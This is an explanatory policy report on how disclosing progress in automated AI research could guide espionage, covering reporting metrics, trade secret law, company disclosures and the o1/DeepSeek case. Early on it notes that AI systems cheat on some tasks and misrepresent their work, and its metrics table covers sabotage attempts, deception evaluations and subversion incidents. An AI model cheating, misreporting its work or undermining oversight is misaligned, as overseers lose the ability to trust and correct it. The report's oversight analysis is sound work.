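# Espionage risk from disclosing progress in automated AI research

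## Automated AI research, its secrets and who tries to steal them

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do parts of AI research and development, from writing code to choosing experiments. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now use those models to help build the next ones. Governments and outside researchers want reports on how far this has gone, because faster research could bring dangerous capabilities sooner and leave fewer people able to check the work. The same reports could help a foreign intelligence service or a rival company decide what to steal, by revealing which methods work and which company has them.

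### The stages of AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages. Researchers first come up with ideas and decide which to pursue. They then design experiments, which includes writing and debugging code and assembling data. Next they run the experiments, often across many machines, and watch for failures. Finally, they analyze the results and use them to develop new ideas. AI can do some or all of the work at any stage: a researcher may ask a model for a few hypotheses, or a team of AI systems may handle the whole process. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025, divides the work by job instead. Research engineers write code, fix bugs and keep experiments from crashing, while research scientists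 form hypotheses, rank ideas and decide who gets computing power. At the time of the workshop, AI helped most with the engineering.

AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic reports that in August 2026 its models completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision. In September OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*). The systems still cheat on some tasks, misrepresent their work and fail at some debugging problems that experienced people can solve.

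### Why outsiders want reports

Outsiders cannot see most of this. Public benchmarks measure what a model can do, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) points out that they cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development inside a company. Companies often use new models internally before releasing them, so a large acceleration could take place with few visible signs. Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe disagreed widely on how likely that is, but broadly agreed that it is possible and warrants preparation now. Most of the evidence now comes from voluntary releases, which are patchy and which companies have some incentive to select with investors in mind. With better data, policymakers could notice an acceleration as it begins and judge whether human oversight is keeping up. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that people need to understand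 how AI drives research inside frontier labs if they are to have a meaningful voice in how AI is developed. OpenAI published it the same weekend that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Fortune, 2026).

### What a thief could take

The most familiar target is the model itself. Model weights are the numbers that define a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model. *Lock down the labs*, part of *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series on AI and national security, describes a model as "just a large file of numbers on a server". A thief with that file and enough computing power to run it can use the model at once and adapt it to new purposes without doing any research. The file alone is not enough to build a better model, although studying the weights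 can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

That ability depends heavily on algorithmic secrets, meaning unpublished knowledge of how to train, run or use models better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, calls these algorithmic insights and groups them by the stage they improve. Some improve training, such as a new architecture or a better way of cleaning data at scale. Some improve a model after its main training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies used to make language models more useful based on people's ratings. The rest make a finished model cheaper to run or more capable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months.

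An algorithmic secret can exist at once as code, as a design document and as something a researcher knows. Smaller secrets are easier to steal. A complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which nobody can memorize, while a tuning trick fits into a few sentences. But a small secret can be as valuable as a large one. Experts at RAND's workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. A thief needs computing power, data and engineers to use such an idea, but the benefit can then outlast that of any single stolen model. Someone who had obtained the core techniques of reinforcement learning from human feedback before their publication would have had no model to deploy, but could have improved every later model of their own.

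Automated research also makes the tools and workflows that make research agents productive a more valuable target. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, and it depends on a harness, the software that gives it tools and instructions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count harnesses among algorithmic insights, but this section treats them separately because a report on automation would describe this part of a company's work most directly. Much of this work is stored as files. One company employee at the Georgetown workshop described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which future models train. The rest is the staff's unwritten judgment about which jobs to give a model and how to frame them to avoid its weaknesses. Toner and colleagues note that the details of how a company fits its models into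 its research could be important to its competitive advantage.

A company's secrets also include its plans for what to try next, and with how many people and how much computing power. Someone can copy a road map or a budget as a file, but an executive can also reveal the gist of one in conversation. RAND's definition covers techniques and know-how and excludes inputs such as computing power, so these plans mostly fall outside it. They are still useful to a rival because they show where well-informed people expect progress. A record of what the company tried and dropped can be useful too. The World Intellectual Property Organization's trade secrets guide treats knowledge of failed attempts as potentially valuable, because a competitor who has it can save the time and money of repeating them.

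### Trade secrets and economic espionage

All of these can qualify as trade secrets in the United States. The definition in the U.S. Code covers methods, codes and plans, "whether tangible or intangible". The owner must take reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western states, facts that an employee memorizes at work can be trade secrets, but skills and talents developed there cannot. This distinction is awkward for AI researchers, because a specific training recipe is protected but a good sense of which experiments will succeed probably is not.

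The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two crimes. The first is economic espionage, which the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* section defines as stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government, its agent or an organization under its control. An individual faces up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million. The second is theft of trade secrets for anyone else's commercial benefit, which carries up to ten years in prison. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also lets owners sue in federal court for damages and an order to stop the misuse. It leaves reverse engineering and independent discovery lawful.

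Publishing a trade secret ends its legal protection. The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office's *Trade secret policy* explains that information stops being a trade secret once it fails to meet even one part of the definition, and information that everyone in the field can read is no longer secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that when an owner publicly discloses a trade secret, the property right in it is "extinguished". The World Intellectual Property Organization notes that a company can still share a secret with a limited number of partners under a confidentiality agreement without losing protection.

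A company loses trade secret protection only for what it reveals. If it reports that it has a much cheaper way to train models but does not describe the method, the method remains a trade secret. Every reader now knows that the method exists, though, and the company has no legal remedy for that, because reading a public report is a lawful way to learn something. Most of the worry about disclosure concerns cases like this, where a company reveals that it has a secret without revealing the secret itself.

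### States and companies as spies

A state that steals AI secrets usually wants national power. It may want to strengthen its military or to catch up with a country that has better chips. Stolen algorithms help it catch up because they reduce the computing power needed for a given result. A company wants a better or cheaper product, or wants to avoid paying for research that a competitor has already done. These motives probably affect what each would take. An intelligence service can run a stolen model in private, while a company that sold a copy of a rival's model would risk a lawsuit and could more easily use a stolen idea without being noticed.

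States and rival companies differ more in their means than in their aims. States have intelligence services, can wait years for a result and can spend far more on stealing a secret than it would sell for. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge that protection against the most capable states could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting of staff and limits on travel and communication, and that some of this might need government support. A rival company has fewer such resources and more to lose in court, but much of what it learns about competitors involves no crime. It can study their products or hire away the people who built them. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a court cannot stop someone from taking a new job, and any conditions it places on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misuse, not merely on what the person knows.

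Commercial theft and state espionage can overlap. The U.S. Department of Justice's *18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Four*, an archived guide for prosecutors, says that a "foreign instrumentality" can be a business that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors, so an employee who steals for a state-backed firm may be committing economic espionage. The criminal law covers conduct outside the United States only if the offender is a U.S. citizen, permanent resident or organization, or if an act furthering the crime took place in the United States. Toner and colleagues suggest that the United States and its allies, for their part, may wish to consider collecting intelligence on automated research inside foreign AI companies.

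### Four channels of disclosure

Who receives the information depends on how a company discloses it. Public disclosures, such as the accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026, are available to everyone, including spies. But unless a law prescribes the contents, the company can leave out whatever it considers sensitive.

Under confidential reporting, a company gives information to a government body or an auditor that must not publish it. The March paper by Chan and colleagues recommends that governments develop systems for this, and Toner and colleagues describe a two-tier arrangement in which the government gets the detailed, sensitive material and the public gets a more general account. How far a company could rely on the government to keep its information secret would depend on the wording of the law. Monsanto, the company in the 1984 case, had to file health and safety data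 with the Environmental Protection Agency to sell pesticides. The Supreme Court found that Monsanto could reasonably expect confidentiality for the trade secrets it filed between 1972 and 1978, when the statute explicitly guaranteed confidentiality, but not for data it filed after Congress changed the law to permit disclosure.

An auditor is an outside evaluator that examines the company and reports its conclusions. The nonprofit evaluator METR published an independent assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026. Some proposals go further and would embed an assessor in the company, with access close to an employee's. Chan and colleagues compare this to how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees power plants. The public reads the auditor's findings, but only the company and the auditor see the underlying evidence.

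The last channel is the aggregate, an industry-wide total or average with no company named. Calculating it requires each company's figures, so companies normally report them confidentially to a government or another trusted body.

Rivals and foreign states already learn a good deal through staff moves, publications, hacking and insiders, and they would continue to do so if companies disclosed nothing. For each channel, only the risk that a report adds to this baseline counts against disclosure. A confidential filing can add more risk than a public report despite having fewer readers, because it may hold in one place details that the company would never publish, while the public report can be more cautious in its contents.

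## What reports on automated AI research would contain

Nobody has settled what a report on AI research automation should include. Chan and colleagues note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or do not specify which figures to report. The most detailed guides are therefore proposals. The March 2026 paper *Measuring AI R&D Automation* lists specific items to report and rates how sensitive each one is. The Institute for Progress, a U.S. think tank, released a broader list the same year. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have voluntarily released some figures.

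### Fourteen metrics and their sensitivity

In the March paper, Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, drawn from experiments on AI systems, staff surveys, records of daily research work, and a company's accounts and staffing data. They recommend combining the metrics because no single one tracks automation perfectly.

| No. | Metric | What it measures | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI research evaluations | AI scores on tasks such as software engineering, replicating papers and picking ideas to test | Low |
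| 2 | Human and AI teams compared | Differences between people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same research tasks | Low to moderate |
| 3 | Oversight red-teaming | Share of deliberate sabotage attempts by an AI system that oversight catches in controlled tests | Low to moderate |
| 4 | Misalignment evaluations | AI systems' tendency and ability to deceive, sabotage or cheat in research settings | Low to moderate |
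| 5 | Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given level of performance | Low to moderate |
| 6 | Staff views | Researchers' own estimates of how they use AI and how much time it saves | Low |
| 7 | AI in high-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run or releasing a model | High |
| 8 | Researcher time | Share of working time that goes to each activity, according to tracking software | Low to moderate |
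| 9 | Oversight retrospectives | Share of AI-generated code and analyses with defects, by level of review | Moderate to high |
| 10 | Subversion incidents | Number and severity of AI attempts to undermine real research | Moderate to high |
| 11 | Research staff | Number and seniority of researchers by team, and the spread of their performance | Moderate to high |
| 12 | Compute distribution | Computing power that goes to each research activity and to customers | High |
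| 13 | Capital share | Computing costs as a percentage of all research and development spending | Moderate |
| 14 | AI permission lists | Actions that AI systems may take, and the human approval each one needs | Moderate to high |

Chan and colleagues rate the sensitivity of only two metrics as plain "high", and one of these is the use of AI in high-stakes decisions. After each such decision, a company would ask the researchers involved whether AI had proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted without much change, and how crucial its involvement was. Chan and colleagues chose this rating because the answers would probably reveal the company's strategy and how it makes decisions.

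The other is compute allocation, which is how a company divides its computing power among training, experiments, internal AI agents and customers. Automation could appear as growth in internal inference, the computing power spent running models for the company's own staff and research agents. Compute allocation is rated high because these figures reveal both a company's resources relative to its competitors' and the productivity of its research. Chan and colleagues note that in 2024 many frontier companies stopped disclosing how much computing power they used for pre-training, the long first stage of training a model. The capital share gets a moderate rating because it shows the basic structure of spending without exposing specific techniques.

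Many of the ratings depend on how much detail is reported. A statement that AI systems cannot change production code on their own is less sensitive than a full list of their permissions. A breakdown of researchers' time into a few broad activities reveals less than a detailed one, which could expose priorities or weaknesses. Compute efficiency is less sensitive if companies report it only as an industry aggregate.

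Chan and colleagues use "sensitivity" broadly and do not separately estimate espionage risk. Several of their reasons for calling information sensitive concern embarrassment, and the information involved would be of little help to a thief. Defects in AI-generated work could raise safety concerns, published salaries could cause resentment among staff, and evidence that AI systems outperform people could alarm the public about jobs. Other reasons relate more closely to security. Detailed results from sabotage tests could expose specific ways to attack a company's systems, and permission lists could expose weaknesses in its internal controls.

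So the ratings are a poor guide to what would help a spy. For that purpose, the defect rate probably ranks too high and compute efficiency may rank too low. Chan and colleagues give efficiency a low-to-moderate rating partly because leading companies may want to advertise it, but advertising an unusually large gain also reveals that a valuable method exists.

Some of the most sensitive metrics are also among the most useful. To predict whether automation will accelerate AI progress, researchers need to know how much more progress additional research effort produces. According to the later paper by Chan and colleagues, estimating this requires data on how companies divide research spending among people, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI systems that do research. These data overlap heavily with the compute distribution and capital share metrics. The March paper recommends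 that governments develop confidential reporting for both metrics, as well as for AI use in high-stakes decisions and subversion incidents, and possibly publish only industry aggregates.

Staff surveys are easy to publish but are weaker evidence. Chan and colleagues rate the risk of disclosing them as low because the answers are subjective and provide little competitive intelligence, but that subjectivity also makes them less useful to a regulator. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied partly on a survey of how staff used the company's models, and concluded that the survey results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its objections included the small sample, the coarse questions and the way the survey framed them. Earlier METR research also showed that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

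### The Institute for Progress's five categories

The Institute for Progress published its list in August. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, name five categories of information that they want to be more widely available:

1. General AI capabilities and the science of AI, such as performance on long or messy tasks, the relationship between resources and capability, and the contribution of each factor to progress.
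2. Capabilities that matter for automating research, including engineering, running experiments and managing a research team.
3. Each company's own automation, including staff numbers, AI usage, the tasks it delegates to AI, the gap between its internal and public models, its training data and its compute allocation.
4. How companies manage the risks of automated research, and incidents that arise from it.
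5. Model behavior specifications, the documents that describe the values and norms a company trains its models to follow. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish theirs.

Much of this overlaps with the 14 metrics, but three items in the category on companies' own automation come closer to revealing technique than anything the March paper proposes.

The first is a breakdown of what drives a company's progress. Fist and colleagues suggest measuring progress in "effective compute", which expresses each improvement as the additional computing power that would have produced the same gain. They would then split the total among pre-training, post-training, algorithms, data, distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and scaffolding (the software around a model). Suppose a company's effective compute grew tenfold in a year, with a factor of 2 coming from more hardware, 1.25 from better data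 and 4 from a new approach to reinforcement learning. A rival could learn from the total that the company is moving quickly, and from the breakdown that reinforcement learning is worth investigating.

The compute efficiency metric does not distinguish between the causes of a gain, which Chan and colleagues list as one of its limitations. This is a real defect for researchers studying automation, because efficiency can improve for reasons unrelated to AI doing the research. But it also gives some protection to companies worried about theft. Fist and colleagues note that even the effect of scaling up reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, a major source of recent progress, remains poorly understood outside the companies. A breakdown of gains by cause would give that information to both researchers and rivals.

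The second item is training data. A general description, such as the proportion of code or of AI-generated text, suggests what a company considers worth training on. A detailed one that covers sources, filtering and proportions starts to reveal the recipe for training the model. AI companies used to publish such details. Fist and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, an early large language model, which described the model's architecture, training recipe and data in detail.

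Last, Fist and colleagues want to know the scale and sophistication of the tasks that a company gives to AI, and how often people review or intervene in each type. A detailed list of these tasks with review rates would record some of the staff's unwritten judgment about which jobs to give a model. If staff rarely checked a certain kind of experiment, for example, a competitor could infer that AI had become reliable at it and try the same division of labor.

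The category on the science of AI also includes scaling laws, which are formulas that relate resources such as computing power and data to a model's capability. With an accurate formula for a new training method, a developer can work out how much to spend on it without running many expensive experiments. Fist and colleagues consider the sensitivity of their list manageable and want companies to publish most of it voluntarily, although they would hold back some information on cutting-edge breakthroughs.

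### What companies already publish

Companies have started to publish figures of this kind, each with its own method. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, covers how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. Its best-known finding is that Claude, Anthropic's family of models, led 26% of research and development work in August, with people supervising only at a high level. Chan and colleagues put the share at 1% in March. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models, so it depends on how a model judges who led a piece of work. Another company could get a different number from the same work by giving its model different instructions.

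The share of code written by AI is simpler to measure. By May 2026, AI systems wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved, up from low single digits in January 2025. Anthropic gave newer figures in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission in October before a planned sale of stock. According to the filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and the amount of code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level.

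The 90% and the 26% are compatible because they measure different things. A model can write nearly all the code for a project while a person decides what to build, corrects its course and judges the result. The volume of code is also a weak measure of progress, because AI makes code easy to produce and not all of it is useful. Anthropic measured judgment more directly in an internal test of whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

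OpenAI reported that in mid-August its coding agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor in its research organization. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the total human working time. Running time doesn't measure the value of the work, since an agent that spends eight hours making no progress still counts as one agent-workday. OpenAI also reported that, at the rates it charges outside customers, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

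Two of OpenAI's other measures relate more closely to the Institute's question about delegated tasks. OpenAI used a classification developed by the research organization Epoch AI to sort its agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and experiment monitoring, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of the output. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks with a known outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

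Google has published less detail. Chan and colleagues cite an earnings call about the last quarter of 2025, in which Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors that AI generated half of Google's new code. That figure covers all of Google, not just Google DeepMind. Google has also reported that its staff use AI to varying degrees in almost all coding, technical design and development of research ideas, and OpenAI has described similarly wide use across its teams. Neither statement shows how much difference the AI makes.

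The research speedup, meaning how much faster AI research goes with AI help than without it, is the hardest figure to obtain because nobody can observe the same company working without AI. METR made the most thorough public attempt to estimate it, using data from Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal model performance, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. This estimate compares the company with its own past, so METR also had to work out how much of the acceleration came from AI. It tentatively attributed about 80% to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

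The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not resemble the rest of research. But even this rough estimate is more informative about the effect of automation than a precise count of AI-written code.

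### From existence to execution

These items can be ranked on a four-step scale by how close they bring a reader to copying a technique. From lowest to highest, the steps are existence (that automation works), size (how much it helps), technique (what produces the gain), and execution (how to carry out the technique).

Suppose, as an invented example, that a company's agents have become good at choosing which small experiments to repeat at full scale. If the company says that AI does useful research there, it discloses the existence of progress. If it adds that research now goes 1.8 times as fast, it also discloses the size. Once it names the choice of experiments as the main source of the gain, rivals know the technique. To reproduce it, they would still need the details of execution, which include the agents' instructions, software and training data.

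| Step | Metrics from the March paper | Items from the Institute for Progress | Published examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence: automation works | 1, 3, 4, 7, 10, 14 | General and research benchmarks; risk management and incidents; behavior specifications | Google's and OpenAI's statements on wide internal use; Anthropic's next-step test |
| Size: how much it helps | 2, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 12, 13 | Staff numbers and AI usage; pace of progress; gap between internal and public models; researchers' impressions | Claude's 26% share; code shares; OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays; METR's twofold estimate |
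| Technique: what produces the gain | None in summary form | Drivers of progress by cause; tasks given to AI; general description of training data; compute by training method | OpenAI's breakdown of agent work, in broad outline |
| Execution: how to do it | None | Detailed training data; scaling laws for a new method | OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 |

Some of these placements are debatable. Behavior specifications contain little about automation, and they rank at the bottom because they describe how a model should behave, not how to train it. The compute distribution reveals size when its categories are broad, but it would reveal technique and rank higher if it separated individual training methods. Researchers' time and permission lists would also rank higher if reported in more detail.

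The scale ranks the metrics differently from the sensitivity ratings. Both metrics with a high sensitivity rating are on the lower two steps, because neither the use of AI in decisions nor a broad division of compute explains how a technique works. They can still be valuable to a rival as evidence of strategy. The scale also misses information that a spy could use even though it doesn't describe a technique. For example, a list of AI permissions might expose a security weakness, and staff numbers by team might show where the knowledgeable people work.

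Most of what companies publish voluntarily shows only that progress has occurred or how large it is, and they hold back much more. For example, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

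Anthropic was also less precise in public about the size of the speedup. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, it stated that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2, thought this more likely too high than too low, and called it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The difference is small, but it matters for oversight because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold based on making two years' worth of past AI progress in one year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use that July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the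 company's early warning threshold.

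## How a report can point a spy to the most valuable secret

If a company reports that automation works, or how much it helps, this may help a spy decide what to steal even if the report reveals no techniques. Attempts on a well-defended company take time and skilled people, and each one risks exposure, so even a large intelligence service has to choose among targets. Targeting value is how much more a spy can expect to gain by knowing which secret, system or person to go after than without that information.

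### Ten projects and two attempts

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose AI companies are running ten secret projects. One is worth 100 to a spy and the other nine are worth 5 each. The spy can try to steal two of the ten, and each attempt has a 30% chance of success.

A spy who knows nothing about the ten projects picks two at random. The projects are worth 145 in total, or 14.5 on average, so the expected value of the theft is 2 × 0.3 × 14.5 = 8.7. If the spy learns from a report which project is the best, the spy goes after that one and any one of the others, and the expected value rises to 0.3 × (100 + 5) = 31.5. The report's targeting value is the difference, 22.8. The report more than triples the expected value of the theft, even though it doesn't explain how any project works or make any of them easier to steal.

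An unreliable report also helps the spy. Suppose the project it singles out is the best one only half the time, and one of the nine lesser ones the rest of the time. That project is worth 52.5 on average. The spy tries it, then tries a second project picked at random from the remaining nine. If the report was right, the second project is worth 5. If it was wrong, the best project is still among the nine, and their average value is about 15.6. The second pick is therefore worth about 10.3 on average, and the spy can expect 0.3 × (52.5 + 10.3) = 18.8.

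The spy may already know which project is best, perhaps from a source inside the company. If the probability of this is *q*, the report adds (1 − *q*) × 22.8 on average, because only a spy who doesn't already know gains the 22.8. That is 11.4 if *q* is 0.5 and 2.3 if *q* is 0.9. This average is the marginal risk of the disclosure, and it depends heavily on what spies already know, which is hard to estimate.

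The result also depends on one project being worth far more than the rest, and on the spy being unable to try them all. If all ten projects were worth 14.5, the report would add nothing. Real research secrets probably do vary widely in value, since a few ideas, such as the transformer's attention mechanism, have mattered far more than most. The report is worth 25.7 to a spy with one attempt, 14.3 to a spy with five, and nothing to a spy with ten, who would try every project anyway. So a pointer may help a small state or a rival company more than it helps the best-funded intelligence services.

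A company can respond by guarding the exposed project more closely. If it cuts the chance of a successful theft there from 30% to 10%, the informed spy can still expect 11.5, more than the 8.7 from choosing blindly. The company would have to cut the chance to about 7% to cancel out the effect of its report.

### What each step of the scale adds

The four-step scale of existence, size, technique and execution shows how much of this value a given report is likely to provide.

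If every company reports that AI does useful research, a spy learns that there is something worth stealing but is no better able to choose among the ten projects. Such a report helps the spy more if only one company makes it, or if it reveals that a specific method works after others had considered it a dead end. Even then, it may mainly help a rival's own researchers, who can invest in the method with more confidence.

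The size of a reported speedup can help a spy choose a company. Suppose the ten projects belong to two companies with five each, and their reported speedups show which company has the best project. The spy now picks two projects from that company's five, whose average value is 24, and can expect 14.4. This is 5.7 more than a blind choice would give, and a quarter of what the spy would gain from knowing which project is best. In practice the gain may be smaller, because companies currently measure automation in different ways and a spy can't easily compare their figures. Policymakers can't easily compare them either, and a common standard that let them do so would also let spies do so.

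Once a report identifies the technique behind a company's gains, the spy knows which project to go after and has the full 22.8. This is the largest increase in targeting value on the scale. Theft may also start to become unnecessary at this point, because a rival with good engineers can try to reproduce a technique from a short description. A report that covers execution has no targeting value for that project, because every reader already has the secret.

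### What rivals learned from o1

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on reasoning tasks. The two releases offer a rare chance to see how much a rival can gain from learning that an approach works.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average with a single attempt at each, while the earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. OpenAI also published charts in which o1's accuracy rose steadily with more computing power, both in training and while the model was answering. The charts were useful to competitors because they suggested that anyone who got the method working could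 improve the results by spending more on computing. OpenAI described the technique broadly, as large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought, but did not publish the details. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing "competitive advantage" among its reasons.

DeepSeek published far more. *DeepSeek-R1*, by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), describes how the company first trained a version called R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone and no worked examples. The model produced a group of answers to each question, and simple rules scored each answer for correctness and format. The training algorithm then favored answers that scored above the group's average. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. The finished R1, which also learned from several thousand example solutions, reached 79.8%, slightly above the December version of o1. DeepSeek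 also released the weights of both models.

| Step | Targeting value in the illustration | OpenAI on o1 | DeepSeek on R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 0 if every company reports it | The method works | The method works, even without worked examples |
| Size | 5.7 | Benchmark scores and charts of accuracy against computing power | Benchmark scores, including comparisons with o1 |
| Technique | 22.8 | Reinforcement learning on the chain of thought, in outline | Training stages, algorithm and scoring rules |
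| Execution | None, because the secret is already out | Withheld | Much of the training recipe, and the weights |

Some evidence suggests that o1 guided DeepSeek's work. *DeepSeek-R1* credits o1 with being the first to improve reasoning by lengthening the chain of thought, and says that how to do this effectively remains an open question. It lists several approaches that other researchers had tried and notes that none had matched o1's general reasoning performance. DeepSeek therefore knew that a solution existed and how well it could perform, and it used o1 as the standard to beat. The short interval between the two releases fits this account, but it would also fit a project already well under way when o1 came out.

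DeepSeek had been working on reinforcement learning for reasoning before o1 appeared, and cites its own papers from 2023 and 2024. OpenAI's outline also left many details unspecified. CSET, the Georgetown center that held the workshop on automated research, wrote just after the release that observers thought OpenAI had trained o1 on step-by-step reasoning examples produced by people. R1-Zero used no such examples, so DeepSeek was not simply following the most popular guess. DeepSeek's paper also has a section on unsuccessful attempts, which suggests that the company still had to search for a solution even though it knew one existed.

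DeepSeek may also have learned from OpenAI's models themselves, through distillation. At a May 2025 House Judiciary Committee hearing (*Protecting Our Edge*, 2025), Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called DeepSeek's progress "straight-up stealing". Helen Toner of CSET replied that distillation was probably one small part of the work, that many U.S. developers use it too, and that DeepSeek had made real innovations. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek later denied that R1's success depended on training on rivals' outputs, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train R1's base model contained many answers from OpenAI's models, from which the model may have learned indirectly. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) said she saw strong evidence that Chinese companies distill U.S. models to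 advance their own research, but considered this far from the only factor in their progress.

o1 probably gave DeepSeek a clear goal and more reason to pursue it, but how much time this saved is unknown. The announcement's effect is also hard to separate from the product's, because anyone with access to o1 could test it and discover that it reasoned unusually well. OpenAI would have revealed that the advance existed, and much of its size, even if it had published nothing. Internal research automation is different because outsiders have no product to test. A report might be their only good evidence that a company's research agents work, so it could reveal more than OpenAI's announcement did. The o1 case is weaker evidence about theft, since it shows how a disclosure might guide a rival's research, not how it might guide a spy.

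### Villasenor's argument about reporting rules

John Villasenor, a professor of law and engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, made the case against reporting rules most directly at the same hearing, on May 7, 2025. One heading in the written testimony of Villasenor (2025) reads "Overly Broad AI Reporting Regulations Would Open the Door to Economic Espionage". The argument has five premises:

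1. Broad reporting rules would lead federal or state governments to build databases about U.S. AI assets.
2. State-sponsored hackers would immediately make such a database a prime target.
3. They would have a strong chance of getting in. Villasenor cites the theft of records on 21.5 million people from U.S. government computers, which became public in 2015.
4. The database would contain details of companies' security measures, which would help the hackers break into the companies.
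5. Once inside, the hackers would steal trade secrets.

Villasenor's example is an October 2023 executive order that was no longer in force by the time of the hearing. It would have required companies to report the location and power of their large computing clusters and how they protected the weights of certain large models. In oral testimony, Villasenor called a database of this information "essentially a target list for cyber espionage" and said such databases "would get hacked", a more certain claim than the one in the written testimony.

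The fourth premise is convincing for the executive order but not for most reports on research automation. A description of a company's defenses helps an intruder get past them, but knowing that research has sped up by a factor of 1.8, or what share of code AI writes, does not. Some of the metrics that Chan and colleagues propose come closer to doing so, especially detailed lists of what AI systems may do without human approval. For the other metrics, the fourth premise would have to be that the stolen figures would show hackers which company or project to attack. This premise is much stronger for a breakdown of techniques than for a headline number. It also makes the argument relevant to public reports, which spies can read without hacking anything.

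Villasenor objects to "overly broad" rules, not to all transparency. In written testimony, Villasenor accepts that companies may sometimes have to give trade secrets to the federal government, but asks that the government expressly promise confidentiality and strictly limit such demands. When a member of Congress asked whether disclosure rules could avoid exposing trade secrets, Villasenor said this was possible in general but probably depended on the sector.

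Toner told the same hearing that security and transparency do not have to conflict. According to the House Judiciary Committee transcript, Toner most wanted to protect the models, the algorithmic secrets behind them and the datasets. The information Toner most wanted disclosed included test results, the goals companies train models to pursue, safety practices and data on companies' internal use of AI. Toner saw little overlap between these lists, and suggested that companies could share any overlapping material with the government through secure channels, or with auditors working on company premises under a confidentiality agreement.

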